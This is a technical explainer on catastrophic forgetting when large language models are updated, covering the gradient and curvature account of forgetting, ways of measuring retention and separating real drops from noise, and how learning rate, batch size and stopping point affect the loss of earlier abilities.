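# Managing catastrophic forgetting when updating large language models

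## What forgetting is and why updating a model causes it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when developers train it on something new. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, it happens after an update, which is any further training that changes the weights in use. "Forgetting" alone means a loss of any size, and "retention" is how much of its earlier performance a model keeps.

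Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, produced a clear case. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, and trained it to reproduce worked solutions to mathematics problems that a larger model had written. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 60.4 to 85.0. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about the form of an answer, fell from 69.2 to 42.3. The damage was uneven: the model got better at graduate-level science questions (42.6 to 55.9) and worse at programming (29.7 to 21.9). Huan and colleagues then trained the same base model on the same problems by reinforcement learning, and that version reached 87.8 on MATH500 with IFEval at 70.0. So learning the mathematics did not in itself require the loss. (A lower score can also mean that the model still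 has an ability and no longer shows it.)

### Weights, loss, gradient and learning rate

A language model is a calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually followed. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a body of text.

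The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. If a weight's entry is 2, adding 0.01 to the weight raises the loss by about 0.02. In the simplest form of training, each step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, multiplies it by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Updating a model repeats this step hundreds or many thousands of times.

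### The kinds of update, and why developers update at all

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Continued pretraining repeats this process on new raw text, such as source code or another language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a question with an example answer and raises the probability of each successive token of that answer.

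In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of copying supplied ones, and a test or a grader scores them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the RL and SFT objectives, which both contain the log-probability of an answer. In SFT, the answer comes from an outside source and always counts positively. In RL, the model has just produced the answer, which is weighted by its "advantage", a number that is positive if the answer scored better than others to the same question and negative if it scored worse. Training on the model's own current outputs is called on-policy, and SFT on somebody else's answers is off-policy. SFT and RL together make up most of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

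Real updates often use several of these methods in sequence. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining to improve coding knowledge, followed by large-scale RL. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the data mix for the first phase emphasized code.

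The alternative would be to train a new model from scratch on the old and new data together. That would avoid most of the problems described here, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rarely do it because pretraining has become prohibitively expensive. Companies that start from another developer's weights, as Cursor did, usually also lack the original training data.

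### What one training step does to the old loss

Call the loss on the new data the new loss, and the loss on whatever the model could do before the old loss. Write *a* for the gradient of the old loss, *b* for the gradient of the new loss and η for the learning rate. A step on the new data moves the weights by −η*b*. To a good approximation, for small steps,

change in old loss ≈ −η (*a* · *b*) + ½ η² (*b* · H*b*)

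The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each entry of the old gradient changes as each weight changes, so the second term measures how sharply the old loss curves upward in the direction of the step.

If a model has only two weights, with *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 1) and η = 0.1, the dot product is −0.5, so the first term raises the old loss by 0.05. The new loss, which is what the training run reports, falls by about 0.125, so the step looks successful.

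The step adds 0.05 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The old loss rises with the first weight and is flat in the second, so all of the harm comes from changing the first weight, which contributes only a fifth of the gain on the new task. Freezing that weight would keep the other four fifths of the gain without raising the old loss, to first order. If the new task's gradient *b* had been (0.5, 1), the step would have lowered the first weight and reduced the old loss by 0.05, so training on one task can also improve performance on another.

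Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the first term on language models of 1 to 7 billion weights. They sorted benchmark questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, trained it on the wrong ones, and computed the dot product between each mastered question's gradient and the gradient of the new material. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the third of mastered questions with the most strongly negative products, and 0.9% of the third with the weakest negative products. Most other pairings of model and benchmark showed a similar pattern, but for one Llama model on medical questions the two groups hardly differed (12.6% against 11.1%). The sign and size of the dot product therefore seem to be a good but imperfect guide to which questions are at risk. With plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B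 forgot more MMLU questions (193) than it learned (127).

The curvature term matters because long pretraining leaves a model near a low point of its average old loss, where *a* is close to zero (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*; Cosentino, 2026, *PLATE*). When *a* is zero, the first term vanishes and only the curvature term remains. The loss on a single question can still have a sizeable gradient when the average loss does not, so this is compatible with the result on MMLU.

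Suppose the old loss in the two-weight model curves equally in every direction, with each gradient entry growing by 4 for every unit its weight moves. The step from before now raises the old loss by only 0.025. A second identical step raises it by 0.075, because the first step moved the weights to a point where the old gradient is no longer zero and conflicts with the new one. The two steps together raise the old loss by 0.1, which is four times the increase from the first step for twice the distance. For small updates, forgetting is roughly half the squared distance moved times the curvature in the direction of movement.

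*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) drew the same link between curvature and forgetting for networks that learn one task after another. Watts and colleagues have since tested the link by changing how a model with 60 million weights was pretrained. They used sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss, and then trained the model on program code. For the same final loss on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model with standard pretraining. The advantage persisted when they compared base models with equal pretraining loss. Most people who update a model cannot choose how it was pretrained, so they control the distance and direction of the update but not the curvature at the start. The formula also holds only near the starting weights, so an update that moves the weights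 far enough can do harm that no calculation at the starting point would reveal.

In practice, almost nobody trains with the plain gradient step. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so a tiny gradient that always has the same sign moves the weight about as far as a large one does. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of forgetting to this effect. A model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and each time another token is the right answer, training adjusts that vector to make its token slightly less likely. If the new data never contains the token, no gradients act in the opposite direction, and Adam turns the small ones into full-sized steps. In five models of up to 1.4 billion weights trained on Korean text, freezing the output-vector entries with the smallest gradients removed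 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Where in the model forgetting arises depends on the data, however. With English instruction data, freezing all the output vectors removed less than 3% of the forgetting in two of three models.

### Why training does not repair the damage

During pretraining, training steps often interfere with one another. A batch of legal text, for example, can raise the loss on recipes. But later batches contain more recipes, and the gradient from their higher loss pulls the weights back. An update on new data alone lacks this correction. The new loss contains no term for the old data, so its gradient does not respond to damage to old abilities, and the training curve does not show that damage.

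Marek and colleagues show forgetting in a simple setting. They trained a transformer (the standard language-model design) with 2 million weights on addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and addition modulo 1000, one after another. With standard training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next one. When they added examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated to the training data, the forgetting disappeared.

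The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the phenomenon in 1989. They taught a small network sums involving a one, then sums involving a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of training on the twos, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference and suspected that the cause was the single set of shared weights that also allows such networks to generalize.

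### Stability and plasticity

A system that learns has to be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep the old. Setting a model's learning rate to zero, for example, would prevent forgetting, but the model would learn nothing from the update. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe a continuum with catastrophic forgetting at one end and entrenchment at the other, where early learning is so fixed that the system barely learns later material.

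Evidence suggests that gains on a new task don't always require a proportionate loss of earlier abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and compared two settings of learning rate and batch size, the number of examples per step. The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a suite of earlier abilities, so choosing by the new-task score alone would have meant losing about nine points to gain one.

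The two-weight example suggests why a model can sometimes learn a new task with little forgetting. Many different settings of the weights solve the new task about equally well, and some of them are much closer to the old model, or differ from it in directions that barely affect the old loss. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracks how far the model's output probabilities on the new task have moved from the original's, as measured by KL divergence. A small model that pretraining has already filled close to capacity cannot learn much more without overwriting something. Short of that limit, the stability–plasticity trade-off still exists, but how much the model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained.

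### What is different about language models

Early research on forgetting used short lists of tasks. An experimenter who had taught a network ones and then twos knew exactly what to test afterwards. A language model's earlier tasks include everything it learned from its training text and in post-training. No one has a complete list of these tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues call the set "vast or even unbounded". People updating a model can therefore test only a sample, and will learn about some losses from users. The tasks include refusing dangerous requests as well as spelling and French grammar, and Marek and colleagues note that forgetting can affect safety behavior as well as accuracy.

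The old data is often unavailable too. It may be proprietary, unpublished or too large to handle. Without it, developers can't use the direct remedy of training on old and new data together, or compute the old gradient exactly, which many of the classical protections need. Much recent work looks for substitutes, either in text the model generates itself or in information about the old data that remains in the weights.

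Old and new abilities share the model's weights. The dot product *a* · *b* is a sum over all the weights, and Yang and colleagues computed it weight by weight. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the gradients for old and new questions agreed on 49.6% of the weights and conflicted on 50.4%. The conflicting weights outweighed the agreeing ones by 1,242 to 710. The test revealed no separate block of "old knowledge" weights that one could simply lock.

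Pretraining can reduce forgetting, but a stronger base model is not automatically safer to update. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which interference vanished once a network had first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain, presumably because new examples then resembled familiar ones. Language models also benefit when new data resembles old data. But in experiments by Watts and colleagues, small models with standard pretraining became more fragile under later fine-tuning the longer they were pretrained.

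### The order of decisions

The order in which someone makes choices about updating a model matters because some choices distort the evidence for the others.

1. Decide which abilities and behaviors have to survive, and measure them on the model before touching it. Without that baseline there is no way to tell a good update from a harmful one.
2. Choose the learning rate, the batch size and the stopping point, judging each trial run by gain and retention together. This comes ahead of any special technique because it needs no new machinery, and because a method can look excellent merely by comparison with badly tuned fine-tuning.
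3. Choose where the training answers come from: outside demonstrations, or the model's own outputs.
4. Decide whether to mix in old data or a stand-in for it, and how much.
5. If important abilities still fall, restrict how the weights may move, by penalizing changes, training a small add-on in place of the full weights, or blocking certain layers and directions. Restrictions can cost learning on the new task, which is a reason to try them late.
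6. Consider averaging the new weights with the old ones, then repeat the measurements from the start on the exact version that will go into use.

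## Measuring what each update costs

The training curve does not show damage to older abilities, so measurement starts with a frozen baseline. This is a saved copy of the exact weights of the model in use and everything else that affects its scores: the prompts, the sampling settings, the limit on answer length and the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. It also helps to keep the model's full output on every test question, because an average score can't separate real changes from noise, or lost knowledge from a change of format.

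The next choice is which old abilities to probe. Any set of probes is only a sample, so it should include subjects far from the new data and tasks like those users give the model. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B at a range of learning rates. At the highest rate, scores on tests where the model writes out its answer fell by about 20 to 49 percentage points. Scores on tests without written answers, which usually compare the probabilities of fixed options, fell by only 3 to 8 points, so those tests alone would have missed most of the damage. The variety of probes matters more than their number, and three can sometimes stand in for nine. Refusals and other safety behavior need their own probes.

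All the probes should run under identical settings after every update, with each run adding a row to a table that starts with the original model. The table should keep every row, because someone who compares each version only with the one before it can approve ten successive one-point drops without noticing that the model has lost ten points.

### Summarizing a series of updates

Suppose that a developer teaches a model one new task per update. Write A(*i*, *j*) for the score on task *j* after update *i*, and *T* for the number of updates so far. Researchers usually condense the table into three numbers, which the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists among the standard measures:

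- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: the sum of A(*T*, *j*) over all tasks, divided by *T*.
- Backward transfer is the mean of A(*T*, *j*) − A(*j*, *j*) over every task except the last. It compares each task's final score with its score just after the model learned it, so a negative number means forgetting.
- Maximum-minus-final forgetting is the mean, over the same tasks, of the highest score from update *j* to update *T* − 1, minus A(*T*, *j*).

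The scores in this table are invented.

| | Contracts (task 1) | Biology (task 2) | Database queries (task 3) | Following instructions (old ability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 45 | 30 | 80 |
| After update 1 | 70 | 44 | 31 | 76 |
| After update 2 | 74 | 80 | 29 | 73 |
| After update 3 | 60 | 76 | 65 | 64 |

Average accuracy is (60 + 76 + 65) / 3 = 67. Backward transfer is (−10 − 4) / 2 = −7, because the contracts score fell from 70 to 60 and the biology score from 80 to 76. Maximum-minus-final forgetting is (14 + 4) / 2 = 9. This is larger than the 7-point average drop because the contracts score had risen to 74 before the third update lowered it.

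These formulas leave out the largest loss in the table, a 16-point drop in instruction following, because no update taught that skill. They come from research in which a network starts out knowing nothing of interest. Someone updating a working assistant mostly cares about what it could already do, so the more useful comparison is between the last row and the first. *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds this comparison to the usual measures as General Ability Delta, the average change from the original model on a set of general tests. Its formula for backward transfer also divides by *T* instead of *T* − 1, which would turn −7 into −4.7 here, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

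The maximum-minus-final measure is biased upward, and the bias grows with the length of the series. If random variation moves each score by about one point, the highest of ten scores will be about 1.5 points above the true level on average, so a model that has not changed will seem to have forgotten about 1.5 points.

### Accuracy, loss and individual answers

Benchmark accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but it depends on the prompt and the answer format. It is also an average, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

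Measuring loss on pretraining text requires no prompts or answer formats. The evaluator sets aside passages that resemble the model's original training data and computes the average loss on them before and after the update. Every token contributes, so even small changes are detectable. Marek and colleagues attribute forgetting to drift on the pretraining distribution, which would make this loss a natural measure of it, although most of their experiments used models of at most 46 million weights. When the original data is secret, the evaluator can use public web text instead.

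*Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows the limits of this measure. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on instruction data for ten epochs (passes through the data) and tracked its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on 10,000 web passages. Perplexity rose throughout. They then trained each version briefly on other web text, which returned perplexity to the original model's level in every case. But the versions with the most instruction tuning still scored below the original on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions. Two models can therefore have the same loss on web text but differ in factual knowledge, presumably because few of the tokens in that text depend on any particular fact. Loss on raw text also doesn't cover abilities that come from post-training, such as keeping to a requested format. I would treat a rise in this loss as an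 early warning of forgetting, and a steady loss as weak evidence that none has occurred.

A third option is to compare individual answers before and after the update. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and questions that go from wrong to right as backward transfer, though this differs from the measure above. It counts them separately because facts are not interchangeable, so a model that forgets one president and learns another has still forgotten one.

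On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among *k* options. If its accuracy is *p*, lucky guesses then make up (1 − *p*) / (*k* − 1) of all questions. A lucky guess before the update followed by a wrong answer afterwards looks like forgetting, and the expected share of such cases is

(1 − *p* before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *p* after)

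Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 2% of the questions, so the corrected loss is 8% instead of 10%. The paper reports about 6%, which does not match its formula. The correction for gains is the same size, so correcting both usually leaves the net change the same.

With this method, Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version with continued pretraining on code. The coder model forgot 7.6% of the answers and gained 6.2%, so the averages alone showed little forgetting. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B looked better than its base model overall, with 8.2% forgotten and 11.0% gained. The largest gains were in mathematics (19.0% gained, 4.2% forgotten) and common sense (17.5% gained, 5.4% forgotten). But on questions about sports and films, it forgot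 16.5% and gained only 5.2%.

### Telling a real drop from noise

A model that answered 700 of a probe's 1,000 questions correctly before an update might afterwards get 60 of those wrong and 40 of the other 300 right. Its score would fall from 70% to 68%.

Both versions answered the same questions, so the appropriate test is a paired one based only on the 100 answers that changed. If the update had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the difference between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10 questions. The actual difference is 20, or two standard errors. Under that assumption, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in either direction is 5.7%, so this is borderline evidence of a decline. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error from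 1.0 to about 2.1 points, and the same drop would then be only about one standard error.

The net drop of two points also hides newly wrong answers on 6% of the questions, or 8.6% of those the model used to get right. The update may not have caused all of them. Models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model will get some questions right on one run and wrong on the next. Running the baseline twice shows how many. If 25 right answers turn wrong between the two runs, only about 35 of the 60 newly wrong answers need another explanation.

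Small drops take a lot of questions to detect. If a tenth of the answers change, it takes about 4,000 questions for a net drop of one point to reach two standard errors, and nearly 8,000 to catch such a drop four times out of five. Testing many abilities at once also produces false alarms. With twenty probes, an unchanged model will show a difference of two standard errors on about one of them, so it makes sense to retest any suspicious result on fresh questions before acting on it.

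These standard errors describe one finished model. A second training run with a different random seed might cause different forgetting, so supporting a claim that one training method causes less forgetting than another requires several runs of each.

### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

When a score really has fallen, the model may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. Either way, users get a wrong answer and the drop counts as a regression, but the repair differs. Hidden knowledge may come back with a better prompt or a little retraining, while lost knowledge has to be taught again.

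The easiest check is to read the failed answers. When Harmon and colleagues gave Qwen's coder models a chat-style prompt with no examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, partly because many answered and then continued into program code, where the scoring software couldn't find the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent forgetting. Strict scoring makes this problem worse. *SAE-FD* (2026) reports that four of the eight tasks in the TRACE benchmark require an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer with one extra word is marked wrong.

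Another check is to measure the probability the model gives to the correct statement, whether or not it produces it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote facts into a model in twenty successive updates. Among the facts that later failed the accuracy test, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when first written. In 68.8% of the responses examined, the model used content from a fact it learned later. The model still retained most of what it had gained on these facts, but newer facts interfered with them. The model also became worse at answering questions about new facts supplied in the prompt, so interference was not the only problem.

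The most informative check is brief retraining. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining did not include the facts in the test, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. Copies taken after the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and copies taken at the end of the new training recovered to 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

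Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on web text to see whether lost scores would recover. For models from the early epochs of instruction tuning, scores on MMLU and ARC returned to the original level or above it. They call this recoverable loss pseudo forgetting. Models from the late epochs still scored below the original level after retraining, and they call the remaining gap actual forgetting. The extra web text could have raised scores even if nothing had been forgotten, so a careful version of this test gives the original model the same retraining.

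Hidden knowledge can even return without any old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly eroded. The researchers explain this with a simplified model. Questions about different facts have much in common, so early training shifts the internal states for all of them, old and new, toward the new answers. The model stops recalling the old facts, but their internal states remain distinct from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift begins to interfere with those too, so training reverses it and recall of the old facts recovers. The slow erosion comes from smaller changes that affect each fact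 separately.

However, recall of old facts does not always recover. When Palit and colleagues used real products and their manufacturers as the new facts, recall of the old ones never came back on its own. It mostly returned when they removed the single largest direction from the update to each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model had therefore retained the old facts. This evidence comes from one small language model, but it is a good reason to test several checkpoints instead of relying on one score from early in training.

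Continued training can erase knowledge that a model still holds but no longer shows in its output. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but could still interpret them in context until training had run orders of magnitude longer. The time until a rule disappeared from the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the internal representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. A model trained on two languages and then on only one showed a similar gap between behavior and representation.

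### Early results from series of updates

Two studies from 2023 shaped the view that language models forget badly when developers update them several times. Wang and colleagues built TRACE from eight tasks, including classifying statements about monetary policy, summarizing meetings, completing code and simplifying German text, with 5,000 training examples each. They trained five chat models on the tasks in order. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score on six general tests fell by just 2.58 points, but that average conceals a collapse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 26.08 to 3.49. Gains in reading comprehension and in answering questions in several languages made up for most of it. The 13-billion-weight version fell from 43.14 to 2.12 on the same test. (The paper's abstract gives 28.8 as the starting score.)

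These models probably had not lost their ability to do arithmetic. They may instead have learned to answer without working through the problem. Two of the eight tasks involve mathematics, and their training answers are numbers with no working. Wang and colleagues also saw general reasoning improve after the science task, whose answers include explanations, and decline after the other tasks. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the TRACE sequence with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on some tasks dropped to zero and then rebounded during later training, which would be surprising if the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

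Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. The models' general knowledge declined further as tasks were added. BLOOMZ-7.1B fell from 33.08 to 25.61 on MMLU, and the 1.1-billion-weight version fell from 27.19 to 23.84. The researchers concluded that larger models forget more, but noted that the larger model had more to lose. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25. By Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing, the share of answers the larger model knew fell from about 10.8% to 0.8%, and the smaller model's share fell from 2.9% to zero. Both had lost almost all the knowledge the test could detect. Harmon and colleagues found the opposite trend in newer models, where the share of answers forgotten after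 instruction tuning fell from 8.5% in the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to 6.7% in the 32-billion-weight one.

### Newer benchmarks and the effect of repeated updates

*SAE-FD* still uses TRACE, with 500 test questions per task. If a tenth of the answers change, the standard error on a single task is 1.4 points. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) instead uses SuperNI, a varied collection of language tasks with written instructions, and Long Sequence, a series of 15 classification tasks. Wang and colleagues warned in 2023 that the Long Sequence datasets were part of a common instruction-tuning collection, so a model may have seen them before the experiment begins. These suites are useful for comparing methods under equal conditions, but they are a poor guide to how a particular update will affect a particular assistant.

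*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting over long series of small factual edits to a model's weights. The benchmark has 6,431 questions and, at regular intervals, tests every fact edited so far. A fact's age is the number of edits made since that fact was edited. Plotting accuracy against age gives a forgetting curve, and the half-life is the age at which accuracy first falls to half its starting level. Only the earliest edits reach the greatest ages, so the far end of the curve is based on few facts and is less reliable.

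Gu and colleagues also measure temporal consistency, the share of correct answers at one check that are still correct at the next. In the example with 1,000 questions, 640 of 700 correct answers stayed correct, or 91%. If ten updates each broke a random 8.6% of the correct answers, only about 41% of the original 700 would stay correct throughout. Average accuracy would fall by just 20 points over those ten updates if each lowered it by two. In practice, updates probably break answers to the same questions repeatedly, so more than 41% would stay correct, but measuring how many more requires a record of individual answers.

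Few studies directly measure how forgetting grows with the number of updates. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four tasks in sequence, and its recall of the first fell from 50.9% to 33.5%, 19.9% and 15.7% as the other three were added. Recall had a half-life of about 1.6 updates, and the largest drop came first. Some of the forgetting was caused by the method's limit on how far the weights can move, and the experiment had no ordinary fine-tuning run for comparison. In Luo, Yang and colleagues' study, LLaMA-7B also lost a great deal on the first task. These results and the rebounds on TRACE give no fixed rate of forgetting per update, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from the first one or two updates.

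## Choosing the learning rate and when to stop

The learning rate is the easiest control on forgetting to adjust, because changing it requires no old data and no new method. It can determine whether an update leaves earlier abilities almost intact or lowers scores on them by thirty points.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with three new tasks: chemistry questions, calls to software tools, and questions from the US bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, and three batch sizes. They ran each of the 21 combinations for two epochs with three random seeds. They tracked nine abilities the model already had, including programming, mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

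The tool-use comparison described earlier used a smaller suite of six tests. The gentler run used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16 examples, and the harsher one used 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64. The harsher run scored 1.03 points higher on the tool-use test, a difference of one question out of 97. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 73.3 to 69.9 in the gentler run and to 40.1 in the harsher one.

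More aggressive training settings sometimes cause more forgetting and also less improvement on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, it gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 points on its other abilities. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost nothing on its other abilities.

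Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found a similar gap. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations from patient notes. Raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ lifted average accuracy on MedCalc from 53.4% to 55.8%, but cut the average score on general tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming from 69.2% to 38.1%.

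The rate that did this damage, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried, so no single rate is safe to copy from one project to another. The safe rate also depends on the form of the training answers. On a task of matching products to search queries, Lin and colleagues found that 5 × 10⁻⁶ did little harm when the answers were only labels, but did more when they included written reasoning. They attribute this to reasoning having more "hard" tokens, which are tokens the model gave a low probability. In their analysis, the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it.

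### Two rules for choosing a setting

Most developers pick the setting with the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives. For a setting *s*, define

G(*s*) = new-task score after training − new-task score before

R(*s*) = average old-ability score after training − average before

R is negative when the model forgets. One rule is to choose the setting with the largest G(*s*) + R(*s*). The other is to fix a forgetting budget B, such as two points, and choose the setting with the largest G(*s*) among those where −R(*s*) ≤ B.

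On the chemistry task, the sum rule led to a model that gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, for a total of 33.2. Choosing by the new-task score alone led to a model that gained 2.2 points more but also lost 7.1 more, which lowered the total to 28.3. The extra gain could also be partly luck, because the chemistry validation set has only 100 questions.

Joshi and colleagues used the same rules to compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. All figures are in percentage points.

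| New task | Method | Gain (sum rule) | Loss (sum rule) | Best gain, budget of 2 | Best gain, budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

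On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT does about as well as SDFT and takes roughly half the resources to train. On the bar exam, SFT could not learn much without forgetting a lot, while SDFT learned more and forgot less. The largest difference was in mathematics, where SFT lost about 19 points and SDFT about 2. Both lost about 23 points on IFEval. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe, but it still needed tuning. On the bar exam, choosing SDFT's settings by new-task score alone raised that score by 0.1 points but lost 3.1 points to forgetting.

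The sum rule can select a model that has lost a lot in one ability. Because R is an average over nine abilities, a nine-point drop in one counts as a loss of only one point, and gains in others can offset it. The SFT model chosen for chemistry lost only 1.4 points on average, but its IFEval score fell by 9.0 while its programming score rose by 5.8. Anyone who depends on a particular ability should set a separate limit on its loss as well as including it in the average.

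### Searching with fewer runs

Training and testing 21 models is expensive. Joshi and colleagues suggest a shorter search:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If the old abilities have fallen by more than two points, try a lower rate. Otherwise try a higher one. Keep halving the remaining range until no rates are left.
3. Take the tested setting with the best sum of gain and retention, and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. If the sum improves, repeat the search at that batch size. If not, stop.

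With seven learning rates, the halving takes three runs and the batch-size check takes a fourth. When Joshi and colleagues applied the procedure to the results they already had, those four runs included the best of all 21 settings on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the search ended 2.72 points short of the best sum, probably because the best setting there lost 9.9 points of old ability and the two-point threshold steers the search away from such settings. A cautious developer may want that, but the search is then limiting the loss of old ability rather than maximizing the sum.

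Settings can also be compared with fewer tests. Of the 84 ways to choose three abilities from the nine, 23 led to the same chemistry settings as the full suite for both SFT and SDFT. Joshi and colleagues tried one of these trios (MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests) on the other two tasks, and it led to the same choices as all nine. The shortcut works because the abilities tend to fall together as training gets harsher. It is only for ranking settings, and the final model still needs the full set of tests because three tests can't reveal a loss in the other six abilities.

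Joshi and colleagues looked for a way to detect forgetting from the training run itself, which would take even less compute because it requires no tests of old abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but neither noticeably separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. This fits the approximation given earlier, in which forgetting depends on both how far the weights move and the curvature of the old loss in that direction.

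### When to stop

Training at a high learning rate and stopping early can cause more forgetting than training at a low rate to the same loss. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at a range of rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on general abilities, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

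According to Rofin and colleagues, this happens because doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the improvement in the loss. The improvement falls short of double because the gradient is less accurate further from where the optimizer computed it. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the representations by 1 unit, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.6 and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 8 then takes eight short steps with a total rotation of 8, or five long steps with a total rotation of 10.

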